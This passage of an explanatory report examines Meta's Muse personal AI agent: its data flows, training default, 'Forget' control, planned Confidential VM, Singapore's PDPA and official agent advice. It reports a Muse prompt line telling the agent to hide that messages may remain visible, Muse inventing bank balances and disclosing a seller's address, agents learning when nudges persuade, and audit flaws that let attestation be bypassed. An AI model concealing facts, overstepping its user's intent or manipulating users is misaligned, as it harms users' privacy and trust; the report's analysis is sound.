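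Sheasha calls the virtual machine the "system of record" for everything a person puts in Muse. He says "limited data" leaves it for inference (running the model) and telemetry (measurements of how the software is working). Data can also leave in other ways.

| Where it goes | What it may include | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | The request, relevant notes, and the text of an email or web page | Choosing the next action or writing a reply |
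| Meta's telemetry | Probably errors, timings and which features people use | Running and repairing the service |
| Meta's product development | "Lessons" with names and identifying details removed | Improving Muse for everyone |
| Meta's model training | Conversations with Muse, unless the user opts out | Developing later models |
| Shops, restaurants and other people | A name, an address, an allergy | Carrying out the task |

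The data sent to the model may be limited in quantity but still very private. If a user asks Muse to answer an email from a doctor, the model has to receive that email.

The privacy risk of the lessons Muse's agents learn is harder to assess. According to TIME, Muse's instructions describe agents on many machines that "teach each other through shared lessons", for example about when nudges are most persuasive. Meta replied that the machines don't pass lessons directly to one another, and that it removes identifying details and uses the results to improve the product. A lesson that people answer reminders more often in the evening exposes nobody, but one about planning meals for a parent of triplets with a rare illness might identify a family even without a name. The agents have to remove the identifying details, and a language model will sometimes miss some.

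### Advertising and purchases

Meta promises that Muse does not share "a person's conversations or the data in their VM" with its advertising systems. If Meta keeps this promise, telling Muse about a bad back should not lead to mattress ads on Instagram.

Using Muse could still affect the ads a person sees without Meta breaking this promise. A user who links Muse to Meta's other services, as Zuckerberg plans to allow, may see different ads there. Purchases might also affect ads. When Muse buys a pair of shoes, the shop keeps its own record of the sale, and many online shops send such records to Meta to measure how well their ads work. These records are neither conversations with Muse nor data from the user's machine. It is unclear whether Meta would treat a purchase through Muse differently from any other.

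To collect its planned commission, Meta or its payment partner must know at least that a sale took place and the amount. But a company that earns commissions has less need to use Muse for targeted advertising. Fried (2026) notes in *Meta's new motto* that this business model won't give Meta the same data for targeting ads.

The advertising promise covers data leaving Muse, so it doesn't limit what Muse takes in from Instagram and Meta's other apps. Some of Muse's privacy options also don't apply when people use Meta AI, the company's chatbot, inside Facebook or Instagram. People who want those options can ask sensitive questions in Muse instead.

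### The training switch

Meta may use conversations with Muse to train its models unless the user opts out. Fried reported this default in the United States, and GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) found the same one in Meta's help pages at the European launch. It is very probably the default in Singapore too. Users can opt out by turning off "Help improve our AI models" in Settings, under Data controls.

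Turning it off also stops Meta from using earlier conversations for future training. That is better than an opt-out that covers only new conversations, but it can't undo training Meta has already finished, because a trained model doesn't keep each conversation as a separate file that Meta could delete. It is unclear whether the switch also stops the shared lessons, which Meta describes as product improvement.

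Meta says it doesn't train on interactions that contain private messages, such as emails and Instagram direct messages. GeekRadar attributes this to Meta's European announcement, and the American one doesn't mention it, so people in Singapore would need to check the terms in their own app before relying on it. It's also unclear whether the exclusion covers later chats about a private message, for example if Muse summarises an email on Monday and the user discusses the summary on Thursday.

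### Can users take their data back?

Meta says people can, at any time, disconnect a service or tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned. Both controls help, but neither fully undoes having given Muse access.

If the user who connected Gmail later changes their mind, disconnecting it should stop Muse from reading new emails. It won't necessarily remove what Muse has already written about the user's mother, so the user also has to ask Muse to forget that. If they ask while Gmail is still connected, Muse may find the receipt again and write a new note. No setting can recall an address that Muse has already given to a shop.

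TIME found that "Forget" may also leave the original message in the chat, and that the agent's instructions include the line "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible". Meta may have wanted to avoid a confusing explanation, but someone who asks Muse to forget a pregnancy or a job search could believe the message is gone when anyone who opens the chat can still read it. Saved conversations have their own controls, which are worth checking too.

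Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, argues in *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* that Muse needs wide-ranging permissions but may not do exactly what its user wants with them. If so, a user may not know what there is to take back.

Meta told TIME that each person stays in control of their Muse, decides how much access it gets, and can make it forget things. That addresses future access well but is less reassuring about data that has already left the machine. The most effective precaution is therefore to turn off training before connecting an inbox, and to connect only the accounts a task needs.

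### Meta's own access

At the American launch, David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs acknowledged that Meta's policy forbids it to look at users' Muse data but that it technically could. Meta runs the servers and can change the software on them. Standard encryption doesn't prevent this access. Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and as it crosses a network, but the text becomes readable in a computer's memory when a model processes it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

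A policy can still offer protection, because most employees follow the rules, and a company can record who opens which files and dismiss people who snoop. But a policy can fail if employees break the rules or the access settings are wrong. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes a settings failure at Meta. The company had misconfigured the lists that control who may open certain data about its staff. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, told employees that Meta needed to "track down every data access".

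Other AI companies have had similar trouble. Some promise business customers not to retain the data they process, but Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that customers have no evidence that the software enforces this. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported privacy failures at several providers, and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, removed 125 connections from its no-retention list.

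A policy also does little against an intruder who breaks into Meta's systems, and a court can order a company to hand over data it can read. Intruders and courts could get much less from Meta if it couldn't read the data.

If users alone could unlock their machines, Meta couldn't search them to investigate a case like the stray bank balances. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists incidents and appeals among the difficulties with such designs, though he argues that technical limits give stronger guarantees than policy alone.

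Tetali leads a team that builds privacy systems at OpenAI, the company behind Dots, so OpenAI is working on the same problem. His argument doesn't establish what protection Dots users have today. Someone choosing between the two agents should compare their current terms on the training default, data deletion and the company's access to user data.

### The promised Confidential VM

In his August manifesto, Zuckerberg said people should be able to use personal agents in a "fully private mode" that not even Meta could see into. Meta's answer is Muse Confidential VM, which it promises will encrypt the whole machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key that only the user holds.

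The design relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the computer's processor creates and enforces. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* uses an industry definition under which unauthorised parties, including Meta, cannot view data even while a program in that area is using it. In outline, the system would work like this:

1. The user's phone or laptop holds the key.
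2. When it connects, the machine in the cloud sends a report with a fingerprint of the software it is running, signed by the hardware. This is called attestation.
3. The user's device compares the fingerprint with those of the versions Meta has published.
4. If they match, the device unlocks the machine. If Meta or an intruder has altered the software, the fingerprint should be different and the device should refuse.

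Meta plans to let selected security firms inspect the source code and to publish the finished programs with a log of every version. Outside checks matter because a user's phone can confirm that the software matches a published version, but not that the published version is safe. Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, is working with Meta on the design.

In the standard version of Muse, the language model runs outside the user's machine, so encrypting that machine alone would not keep conversations from Meta. The model would also have to run on protected hardware. A user who loses the encryption key might lose everything on the machine, unless Meta provides a safe way to recover it.

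Meta said in September that it would introduce Confidential VM "later this year". TIME reported on 6 October that it was not yet available, and Meta does not appear to have announced its release by the European launch on 7 December. Users in Singapore therefore probably have the standard machine, which Meta can technically read.

### What an audit of WhatsApp suggests

Meta has already built a smaller system of this kind for WhatsApp, called Private Inference or Private Processing. It lets people use AI for tasks such as summarising unread messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) required that no other system, including Meta's own, be able to access the messages while the service handled them.

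*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the first design before the launch. Eight were serious enough that an attacker could have got round the privacy guarantees.

Several of them undermined attestation. The system took its software fingerprint before loading some configuration files, so a malicious Meta employee could have used those files to add a program that copied every message without changing the fingerprint. An attacker who broke into one protected machine could also have saved its attestation report and reused it indefinitely. A fake server could then have presented the old report to users' phones and received their messages. Meta fixed this by tying each report to a single connection.

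Meta fully resolved 16 of the problems before the launch and partly resolved four. It left the remaining eight, which were minor, and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that these systems can protect privacy, but only if the developer gets hundreds of details right. The serious faults were in Meta's implementation, not the basic idea.

The audit is an encouraging sign that Meta is willing to let outsiders look for flaws and to repair those they find, but it also suggests that the first version of Confidential VM will have flaws. Muse is probably harder to protect than a tool for summarising messages, because it keeps data for months, opens unfamiliar websites and runs programs it wrote itself. Even a flawless design would require some trust. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that users of such systems depend on the hardware's manufacturer and on the systems that monitor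 abuse, among others.

Confidential VM would also not stop a prompt injection, because the agent would still need to read the user's files.

### People who never signed up

Muse's notes can include people who don't use it. In Meta's dinner-party example, for instance, the dietary restrictions are those of the user's friends. TIME found that the hourly pages cover non-users, and security researchers found that the app extracted information about users' personal contacts, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI collects private user data*.

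Suppose Mei Ling emails a friend that she has coeliac disease and has just moved to Bedok, and the friend later connects Gmail to Muse. Muse may then have a page with her illness, her neighbourhood and the state of their friendship. She gets no notice, and she has no Muse account where she could change a setting. According to *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026), there is no way to opt out.

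Avoiding Muse gives a person little control over whether they appear in its notes, because even modest uptake could affect a large share of the population. If 3% of people in Singapore used Muse, and the users were spread evenly, someone with 50 friends, relatives and colleagues would have about a 78% chance of knowing at least one user (1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). That user might never connect the relevant account, so the chance of appearing in Muse's notes would be lower.

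Meta told TIME that Muse remembers "information about others that you choose to share". But only the user makes this choice, not the people the information is about. Users who connect an inbox such as Gmail may not choose very deliberately, since few reread years of email first.

Muse does more with personal details than the address books and diaries in which people have always kept facts about their friends. In Meta's defence, Mei Ling's email was already on Google's servers, and a host who remembers her illness is doing her a favour. But an old email is hard to find among thousands of others, while Muse can collect scattered details on one page and keep it up to date. Muse also takes part in its user's conversations with other people, as it did when it gave a Marketplace buyer a seller's address.

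Confidential VM would prevent Meta from reading Mei Ling's page, but her friend's agent would still have it. For now, the practical way to remove the page is to ask the friend to make Muse forget her, which Mei Ling can do only if she knows the friend uses Muse.

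## How does Singapore's data protection law apply to Muse?

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) very probably covers Muse. It gives Muse's users fairly clear rights against Meta, but much less protection to people whose details reach Muse through someone else's inbox. The Act governs how private organisations collect, use and disclose personal data, and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) enforces it. The PDPC is legally the same body as IMDA, which also writes Singapore's AI governance frameworks.

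No published decision appears to apply the Act to a personal AI agent. The duties are settled law, but how they apply to Muse is open to interpretation, and the PDPC or a court could disagree with some of the readings below.

### Does the Act reach Meta?

The *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* places its duties on "organisations". The text on Singapore Statutes Online defines these to include any company or individual, whether or not it was formed under Singapore law or has an office in Singapore. Being American therefore doesn't exempt Meta. Meta also offers Muse to people in Singapore at local prices and with local partners, so it would struggle to argue that it doesn't handle data there.

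It is less clear which Meta company is responsible. The Act makes an organisation responsible for personal data in its possession or under its control, which points to the company that runs Muse's servers and decides what happens on them. That is probably Meta Platforms, Inc., the American parent, rather than the Singapore subsidiary. Meta has a supplemental privacy policy for Singapore (Meta, 2026), but it covers Meta accounts and the company's devices, and it took effect in March, six months before Muse came out. The terms users accept in the Muse app should name the company.

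Whichever company is responsible under the Act must appoint someone to oversee compliance, publish that person's business contact details, and have a process for handling complaints. Meta can't avoid these duties through its terms of service, because performing a contract is not an excuse for breaching the Act.

### Does Meta decide, or only process?

A company that processes data purely on behalf of another organisation is a "data intermediary". If it does so under a written contract, most of the Act doesn't apply to it. It doesn't have to get consent or answer requests for access, but it must still protect the data, stop keeping it once there is no reason to, and tell the other organisation about a breach.

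Meta can reasonably argue that it is an intermediary for at least some of what Muse does, because the user chooses the task and connects the accounts, and Muse Secure VM resembles a rented computer. An intermediary must work for another "organisation", but the Act defines that term to include individuals, so on a literal reading a user planning a holiday could count as an organisation.

The exemption applies only to processing done for the other party's purposes, however, and Meta has purposes of its own. This suggests taking Muse's activities separately:

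| What Muse or Meta does | Whose purpose it serves | Meta's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an email the user has approved | The user's | Possibly an intermediary |
| Keeps hourly notes on the user and their friends | Partly the user's, but Meta designed the notes | Probably has the full duties |
| Turns agents' experience into product lessons | Meta's | Has the full duties if the data still identifies people |
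| Trains models on conversations | Meta's | Has the full duties |

The PDPC's 2026 guidelines on generative AI also cover when the provider of an AI system is an organisation in its own right and when it is an intermediary, according to a law firm's summary, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026). The June draft put the full duties on a provider that collects its users' prompts, according to DSCI's *Brief on Proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data*. Meta collects prompts and, by default, trains on them, so on balance it would be risky for Meta to treat itself as an intermediary for Muse as a whole.

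### Consent from users

Under the *Personal Data Protection Act 2012*, an organisation needs a person's consent to collect, use or disclose their data unless an exception applies. Consent is valid only if the organisation has told the person what the data is for.

Consent is easy to establish for ordinary errands. A person who voluntarily gives data for a purpose is deemed to consent to its use for that purpose, if it is reasonable for them to provide it. Someone who gives Muse a phone number to book a table is therefore deemed to consent to the restaurant receiving it. Another rule covers the chain of companies involved in a contract, so Agoda can pass a guest's name to the hotel without asking again.

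Training is harder to justify this way, because someone who asks for a dinner booking isn't offering the conversation as training material. Meta could rely on express consent, if its sign-up screens explain the training clearly and the user agrees. It could also try "deemed consent by notification", which treats silence as consent if the organisation meets three conditions beforehand:

1. It has assessed the planned use and found that it isn't likely to have an adverse effect on the person.
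2. It has taken reasonable steps to bring the use and its purpose to the person's attention.
3. It has given the person a reasonable period and a reasonable way to object.

Muse's training switch gives people a way to object. But people who never open Settings won't see it, so Meta would also need a more prominent notice. The first condition may also be difficult to meet, because people tell an agent so much about their health and families.

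The Act also forbids companies from requiring people to consent to more use of their data than is reasonable for providing the service. Meta probably complies with this rule on training, since people can turn training off and keep using Muse.

Users can withdraw consent at any time by giving reasonable notice. Meta would then have to stop using the data and make its contractors stop, unless the law lets it continue without consent. Withdrawal doesn't by itself require Meta to delete the data, and the Act gives users no general right to have it erased.

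An organisation that receives notice that a person is withdrawing consent must tell them the likely consequences. TIME found an instruction not to tell users that their original messages may remain visible. That instruction looks hard to defend if asking Muse to "forget" something counts as withdrawing consent. Meta could reply that "forget" is just a product feature and that a formal withdrawal must go to its privacy contact. But a user who pressed a control labelled "Forget" would have good reason to think they had given notice.

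### The July 2026 guidelines

The PDPC published its *Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* on 20 July 2026, after a month of public consultation and about three months before Muse reached Singapore. Josephine Teo, the minister, announced them that day (Berita Harian, 2026).

Their best-known requirement is the AI-specific notice. A company that needs consent to train or fine-tune a generative model on a large scale must expressly mention that use in its notice. Companies had often relied on general privacy notices that mentioned developing new products, but Baker McKenzie's *Singapore AI specific notification requirement* (2026) explains that this wording is no longer enough to obtain such consent.

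The PDPC gave two reasons, according to Berita Harian, and both apply to an agent that reads inboxes. The first is that a trained model may reveal sensitive data, such as health and credit records or information about children. The second is that data already used in training is difficult to delete or correct.

The PDPC doesn't prescribe what the notice must say or where it must appear, though it suggests using the app or a dedicated web page to explain the types of data. Muse's switch is labelled "Help improve our AI models", which is much more specific than "new product development". Whether Meta complies depends on what else it tells people in Singapore before using their data for training. The one registration message Koh describes warns that Muse may make mistakes but doesn't mention training.

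Berita Harian describes the notice as compulsory, but the guidelines are titled "advisory". The Act imposes a binding duty to tell people what their data is for. The PDPC's view that a general notice doesn't satisfy this duty is an interpretation that a court could reject. But the PDPC also investigates complaints and imposes fines, so a company that ignores its interpretation should expect to defend that choice.

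Lawyers describe the guidelines' scope differently. Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's PDPC issues new advisory guidance on use of personal data* (2026) presents them mainly as the PDPC's views on training. CADE's *Singapore issues guidance on using personal data in generative AI systems* says they also cover organisations that process personal data through systems already in use. The PDPC's one-line description mentions "models and systems", which favours the broader reading.

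However, the notice matters most for training. Rajah & Tann's *Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development* (2026) indicates that the PDPC welcomes such notices for later uses of AI but puts less weight on them there. During the consultation, the PDPC also asked about data risks specific to agents, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC consults on proposed Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data* (2026). So the guidelines are relevant to an agent in use, but they are much more specific about how its maker trains the model. When Muse reads an email or sends an address, the Act's general duties matter more than the guidelines.

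### Notes, guesses and inventions

An organisation may use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances, even if the user has agreed to everything. A note that a user is free on Saturdays easily meets this test, but a note that the user gives in to prompts more readily after 10 pm is more doubtful. It would be much more doubtful if Meta used that note to sell things.

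Muse's guesses count as personal data too. The Act's definition covers data about an identifiable person "whether true or not", and expressly recognises data that an organisation derives from other data. This matters for the stray bank balances that Meta says Muse invented. If Muse tells a user that they have $5,899.57 in an account that doesn't exist, the statement may still be personal data about that user.

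The duty of accuracy requires an organisation to make a reasonable effort to ensure that the data it collects is accurate and complete, but only if it is likely to use the data for a decision that affects the person or to disclose it to another organisation. Muse might do either when it tells a restaurant about an allergy. Meta could argue that it "collects" an email but not a mistake its model makes when summarising that email. That is a fair reading of the word, but it would leave the duty with little effect on language models.

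Users can also ask Meta to correct an error. Unless it has reasonable grounds to refuse, Meta must make the correction and send it to organisations that received the wrong data in the past year. It doesn't have to change an opinion. "Allergic to shellfish" is clearly a fact, but "has a tense relationship with her sister" could be a fact or an opinion.

### Access

If a person asks, an organisation must give them the data it holds about them and explain how it has used or disclosed that data, or may have done so, in the past year. Muse's file browser already gives users much of the data. The explanation may be more useful, because users can't see whether Meta used a conversation for training or for a product lesson.

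When someone requests their data, an organisation must normally withhold anything that would reveal information about another person. This rule doesn't apply to data the requester provided or generated by using the service, so Meta couldn't refuse to give users their own chats just because the chats mention friends.

If Meta refuses a request, it must keep a copy of the data for a set period, and the person can ask the PDPC to review the refusal. Users can't yet require Meta to send their data directly to a rival agent. Parliament has passed a right to data portability, but Linklaters' *Data Protected Singapore* says the right still has no start date.

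### Security and retention

Meta must make "reasonable security arrangements" to prevent unauthorised access, use or disclosure. The duty covers snooping employees as well as hackers. It applies even if Meta is only an intermediary, so it is the most dependable protection in the Act for anyone whose data is in Muse.

A successful prompt injection wouldn't automatically put Meta in breach, because the test is whether its safeguards were reasonable. According to DSCI's summary, the PDPC's draft treated prompt injection as a risk organisations must protect against. Meta could point to Sentinel, the password vault and the bug bounty. The PDPC could reply that Meta connected the agent to people's inboxes even though it had itself called prompt injection unsolved. The case against Meta would be strongest if it knew of a particular flaw and didn't fix it.

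The retention rule requires an organisation to delete personal data, or cut its link to the person, once the data no longer serves its purpose and the organisation has no legal or business need for it. This limits Muse less than it limits a hotel that keeps copies of guests' passports. The hotel's need for a copy clearly ends at some point, but Muse remembers details so that it can use them later, and Meta can say that almost any of them might become useful. The rule should limit Meta more after someone closes their account.

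### Sending data abroad

An organisation can send personal data out of Singapore only if the data will have protection comparable to the Act's. Meta does not appear to have said where it runs Singapore users' virtual machines. If either the virtual machines or the language model is in another country, nearly every request involves a transfer.

The rule is unlikely to stop Meta, since a large company that already moves data around the world should be able to comply. Companies can do so with a binding contract or a recognised certification, among other ways, and the government expanded the list of certifications from 2 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cross-border data transfer regulations in Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026).

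### When must Meta report a breach?

An organisation that has reason to believe a breach has occurred must assess it quickly. The PDPC generally expects this to take no more than 30 days. If the breach is notifiable, the organisation must tell the PDPC within three calendar days of finishing the assessment. A breach is notifiable for either of two reasons:

- **Harm:** it is likely to cause significant harm to someone. The organisation must usually tell the affected people as well.
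- **Scale:** it affects at least 500 people. The PDPC must know, but the people affected need not unless significant harm is also likely.

The law presumes significant harm when certain details, including many kinds of financial and health information, leak together with a person's full name, alias or identification number. If Muse sent one Singapore user's bank balance to another user along with the owner's name, Meta would very probably have to report it, even though only one person was affected. If the message didn't include the name, the presumption might not apply, and Meta would have to judge the likely harm for itself.

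Two exceptions to the duty to notify matter for Muse. A breach that stays inside one organisation isn't notifiable, so if a Meta employee secretly read someone's Muse files and passed nothing on, Meta might be in breach of its security duty but wouldn't have to tell the user. Meta also doesn't have to notify people if a technical measure already in place makes significant harm unlikely. Strong encryption can do this, which would give Meta another reason to release Confidential VM.

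### A non-user in somebody else's inbox

The Act is weakest for someone like Mei Ling, the invented non-user whose coeliac disease Muse learned about from a friend's Gmail account.

The friend has almost certainly done nothing unlawful, because the Act's duties don't apply to an individual acting in a "personal or domestic capacity", and keeping up with friends is a personal activity. The exclusion can stop applying if what the person is doing changes. The PDPC's *Advisory Guidelines on the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) for Selected Topics* (2024) discuss whether someone who took a photograph in a personal capacity is still acting in that capacity when they enter it in a competition. A private tutor who lets Muse answer parents' emails is running a business, so the tutor would have the Act's full duties towards those parents, including for any personal data Meta processes on the tutor's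 behalf.

The better reading is that the exclusion protects the friend but not Meta, because it covers "any individual" and Meta is a company that runs Muse as a business.

Meta could also reach much the same result if it is only the friend's data intermediary. Neither Meta nor the friend would then need Mei Ling's consent, and nobody would owe her the main duties. A regulator might well resist this interpretation, since one stated purpose of the Act is to recognise people's right to protect their personal data. But the result isn't absurd, because people have stored letters and photographs of their friends with cloud companies for years, and few would expect the storage company to contact everyone in them.

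If Meta does have the full duties, it needs a legal ground for using Mei Ling's data. Consent is hard to rely on because she gave the information to a friend, not to Meta, and the friend wasn't acting on her behalf when connecting Gmail. Meta also can't treat her silence as consent, because it hasn't sent her a notice.

A more promising route for Meta is an exception in the Act's First Schedule, which allows an organisation to use data without consent when another individual has provided it to receive a service for their own personal or domestic purposes. For example, a florist can use a recipient's address to deliver a bouquet that someone else ordered. The exception fits Muse well when the friend asks for a restaurant with gluten-free food. It fits less well when Muse adds to a page about Mei Ling every hour without being asked, although Meta would say that remembering people is part of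 the service. It doesn't naturally cover training a model, because that is for Meta's benefit.

Meta might also claim a general "legitimate interests" exception. To do so, it would have to assess the likely effects on people like Mei Ling, show that the benefits outweigh any remaining harm, and disclose that it relies on the exception.

When these exceptions let an organisation act without consent, it generally doesn't have to notify non-users, and they have no consent to withdraw. Meta could therefore lawfully carry on even if Mei Ling objected. By contrast, Britain's data regulator, the ICO, told Meta before the UK launch that "the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data (*Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026).

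Mei Ling still has some rights. Meta's purposes for using her data must be reasonable, and it must keep the data secure. Any individual has a right of access, so she can ask Meta what Muse holds about her even without an account. But she might receive very little, because Meta would have to find her data in other people's virtual machines, which its own policy forbids staff to look inside. It would also have to withhold anything that revealed data about her friend, or that identified the friend as the source without the friend's agreement.

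### The Marketplace address under Singapore law

Matt Robb's experience in Toronto would raise different issues in Singapore because Muse gave away Robb's own address. A similar case would be a seller in Tampines letting Muse answer Marketplace buyers, and Muse sending one of them the seller's address and a time to visit.

Meta's best defence is that the seller consented by turning on replies. Buyers usually need an address to collect items from, so a seller might expect to give one out at some point. Meta could also argue that Muse was only the seller's tool, so the seller made the disclosure.

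The seller's best answer is that consent covers only the purposes Meta explained. If the permission screen mentioned "replying to buyers" but not addresses or visits, permission to discuss the keyboard's condition shouldn't extend to inviting a stranger home. The seller may have given Muse the address for a different purpose, ordering deliveries. This seems the stronger argument, but it depends heavily on the screen's wording. If the screen clearly included arranging pickups, Meta would probably win.

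The case against Meta would be stronger if Muse had offered the address of the seller's mother as the pickup point. The seller's permission doesn't count as the mother's, and nothing suggests she asked anyone to act for her. The exception for personal services might still apply if the seller had told Muse to use the mother's flat, but it would be harder to apply if Muse had found the address in an old email and chosen it by itself.

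Neither version would probably be a notifiable breach. Sending one seller's address to one buyer affects far fewer than 500 people, and an address isn't in the same category of data as a bank balance or a diagnosis. Meta would still have to consider whether significant harm was likely, for instance if the seller was hiding from a violent former partner.

### Fines and orders

The PDPC can order an organisation to stop using data or to destroy data that it collected unlawfully. It can also accept a written undertaking to fix a problem. It can fine an organisation that broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

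The maximum fine is 10% of the organisation's annual turnover in Singapore if that turnover exceeds S$10 million, and S$1 million otherwise. The 10% limit took effect on 1 October 2022 under the *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2020*. A company with S$500 million of turnover in Singapore could be fined up to S$50 million.

The limit on the fine excludes Meta's revenue from outside Singapore. It also depends on which Meta company is responsible, because the PDPC would take the turnover from that company's latest audited accounts, and the American parent and a Singapore subsidiary might report very different figures for Singapore. An order to delete data or change how Muse works could well cost Meta more than the fine.

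### Can a person sue?

Anyone who suffers "loss or damage" directly because an organisation breached certain duties, including those on consent, purpose, access and security, can sue it. The court can award damages or issue an injunction, which orders the organisation to do or stop doing something. If the PDPC has already made a decision on the same breach, the person must wait to sue until that decision can no longer be appealed.

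The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Reed, Michael v Bellingham, Alex* (2022). Alex Bellingham had worked for a group that managed investment funds, then joined a competitor. In 2018 he emailed Michael Reed, an investor in one of the group's funds, to offer new opportunities when that investment ended. Reed was surprised that Bellingham knew about his investment and asked how Bellingham would protect the information. He replied that Reed's details were on LinkedIn.

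A district judge ordered Bellingham not to use Reed's data. The High Court agreed that Bellingham had broken the rules on consent and purpose but set the order aside, holding that neither distress nor loss of control over personal data was "loss or damage". The Court of Appeal held that emotional distress counts but loss of control doesn't, as Drew Network Asia's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of "Loss or Damage"* explains. The court found that Reed had suffered distress and restored the order.

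Mei Ling may dislike the idea of a page about her illness on a machine she can't see, but that is little more than loss of control. To have a claim, she would have to show real distress, since the court said that minor annoyance isn't enough. A seller who finds a stranger at the door at night has a much stronger claim, as does someone whose diagnosis Muse sends to a colleague.

A claimant must prove that Meta broke the Act and that the breach directly caused their distress. Meta holds most of the records needed to prove this. A user's activity record could help, but non-users don't have one. A lawsuit would also be expensive for a modest award, so a complaint to the PDPC is more realistic for most people.

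### Has the PDPC acted?

There was no public sign by early December 2026 that the PDPC had opened an inquiry into Muse or made a decision about it. *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* (Lee, 2026) reported on 6 November that Singapore's authorities had published general advice on using personal agents. That advice is for users and isn't a finding against Meta.

The lack of news is only weak evidence that the PDPC has no concerns, because the PDPC can investigate without announcing it and Muse had been available in Singapore for less than six weeks. Someone with a complaint would normally write first to the privacy contact that Meta must publish. If Meta's answer is unsatisfactory, they can go to the PDPC, which may send the dispute to mediation even if neither side agrees.

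## What have Singapore's authorities asked of AI agents and their users?

Singapore's authorities have asked people to give personal agents as little access as they can and to approve important actions themselves. They have also asked organisations that deploy agents to follow a voluntary framework. Neither is legally binding, but Meta must still follow existing laws such as the PDPA. In Britain, Meta has agreed to a monitoring scheme for Muse with the data protection regulator. Singapore has no public equivalent.

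### The advisory of 6 November

Nine days after Muse reached Singapore, the Cyber Security Agency (CSA), the Government Technology Agency (GovTech) and IMDA published advice on using personal AI agents. The original is a PDF named "Using Personal AI Agents Safely and Securely", available from CSA's *Joint Advisory by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026). AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) lists Dots, Hermes, Muse, Grok Bot and OpenClaw as examples of such agents.

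It was at least the third official warning about agents in six months. On 14 May, IMDA told organisations and consumers not to give OpenClaw unrestricted access to sensitive files and systems, because a badly configured copy could end up "running amok", according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026). CSA published its own OpenClaw advisory two weeks later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Agency published advisory on cybersecurity risks of OpenClaw* (2026). An earlier IMDA leaflet for the public, *Safe & Secure Use of Generative AI for Individuals*, advised people using tools such as chatbots and image generators to protect their information and check the output. That advice is not enough for a program that can also take actions.

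The agencies warned that an agent may expose sensitive information, make mistakes or do more than its user intended. Some agents keep working in the background, and a malicious website or message could trick an agent into doing harm. The agencies wrote that people "cannot treat them like human assistants" by giving agents the same broad access and trust. Lee and AsiaOne between them describe five steps.

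| Step | What the agencies advise |
|---|---|
| Limit access | Connect only the apps a task needs, starting with something low-risk such as a secondary email account. Keep agents out of banking, government and healthcare accounts. Ask an employer before connecting a work account. |
| Control important actions | Start with read-only access. Require permission before the agent sends messages, deletes or shares files, or posts publicly. Choose one-time approval over "always allow". |
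| Understand how the provider uses data | Find out what it collects, who receives it, how long it keeps it, and whether it uses it for training or advertising. Delete memories that are wrong or unnecessary. |
| Guard against scams | Watch the agent while it browses, limit who can give it instructions, and install agents and add-ons only from trusted sources. |
| Consider other people | Think about whether friends, relatives and colleagues would mind. Say when an agent has written or sent a message. Don't tell it to get round paywalls or login requirements. |

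Much of this advice is easy to follow in Muse, which has read-only connectors, narrow permissions and an activity record. The advice on passwords is harder to follow. The agencies say users should never share passwords or one-time passwords (the codes a service sends to confirm a login) with an agent, yet Muse may need a stored login to use a shop that has no connector. Muse's vault hides the password from the agent, but the user has still given the password to Meta. Someone who followed the advice strictly would use Muse only through connectors or on sites that don't need a login.

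Users can also expose one-time passwords to an agent by accident if they let it read the inbox that receives them, so the agencies suggest a separate email account for authentication messages. If Android users let Muse read their notifications, it may also see codes sent by text message, unless the phone hides them.

For services that use Singpass, the national digital identity, the agencies recommend passkeys, which are login keys that stay on the user's device. They advise users to complete each Singpass login themselves and refuse any request they weren't expecting. If a scammer steered an agent to a government website, the agent then couldn't get past the login page.

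The agencies' most useful advice may be "Do not rely solely on chat instructions to limit your agent's actions". They warn that an agent may not follow such instructions every time. Matt Robb gave Muse this kind of instruction after the Toronto visit, when he told it never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. The agencies prefer limits in the settings of both the app and the connected service. For Gmail, that means also checking the Google account's list of programs with access.

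If an agent misbehaves, the agencies advise users to stop it, disconnect the affected accounts, change their passwords and look for changes they didn't make. They mention email forwarding rules, which are easy to overlook and could keep sending copies of the user's mail to an attacker long after the agent has stopped. They also recommend saving the activity record before deleting any suspicious memories or tasks, since the record may be the best evidence of what happened. People who suspect a scam can call the ScamShield Helpline on 1799, and CSA's SingCERT team takes reports of hacked accounts and devices.

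Following all of this advice would make Muse considerably less useful. Muse would find no old restaurant bookings in a new secondary email account, and users save little time if they have to watch the agent browse. The agencies suggest starting with a secondary account so that people can give the agent more access as they learn what it does with it.

The authorities also remind users that they remain responsible for what agents do on their behalf and may be liable, depending on the circumstances and the law. The reminder doesn't settle how a court would divide a particular loss between a user, Meta and a shop.

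### The Agentic AI framework

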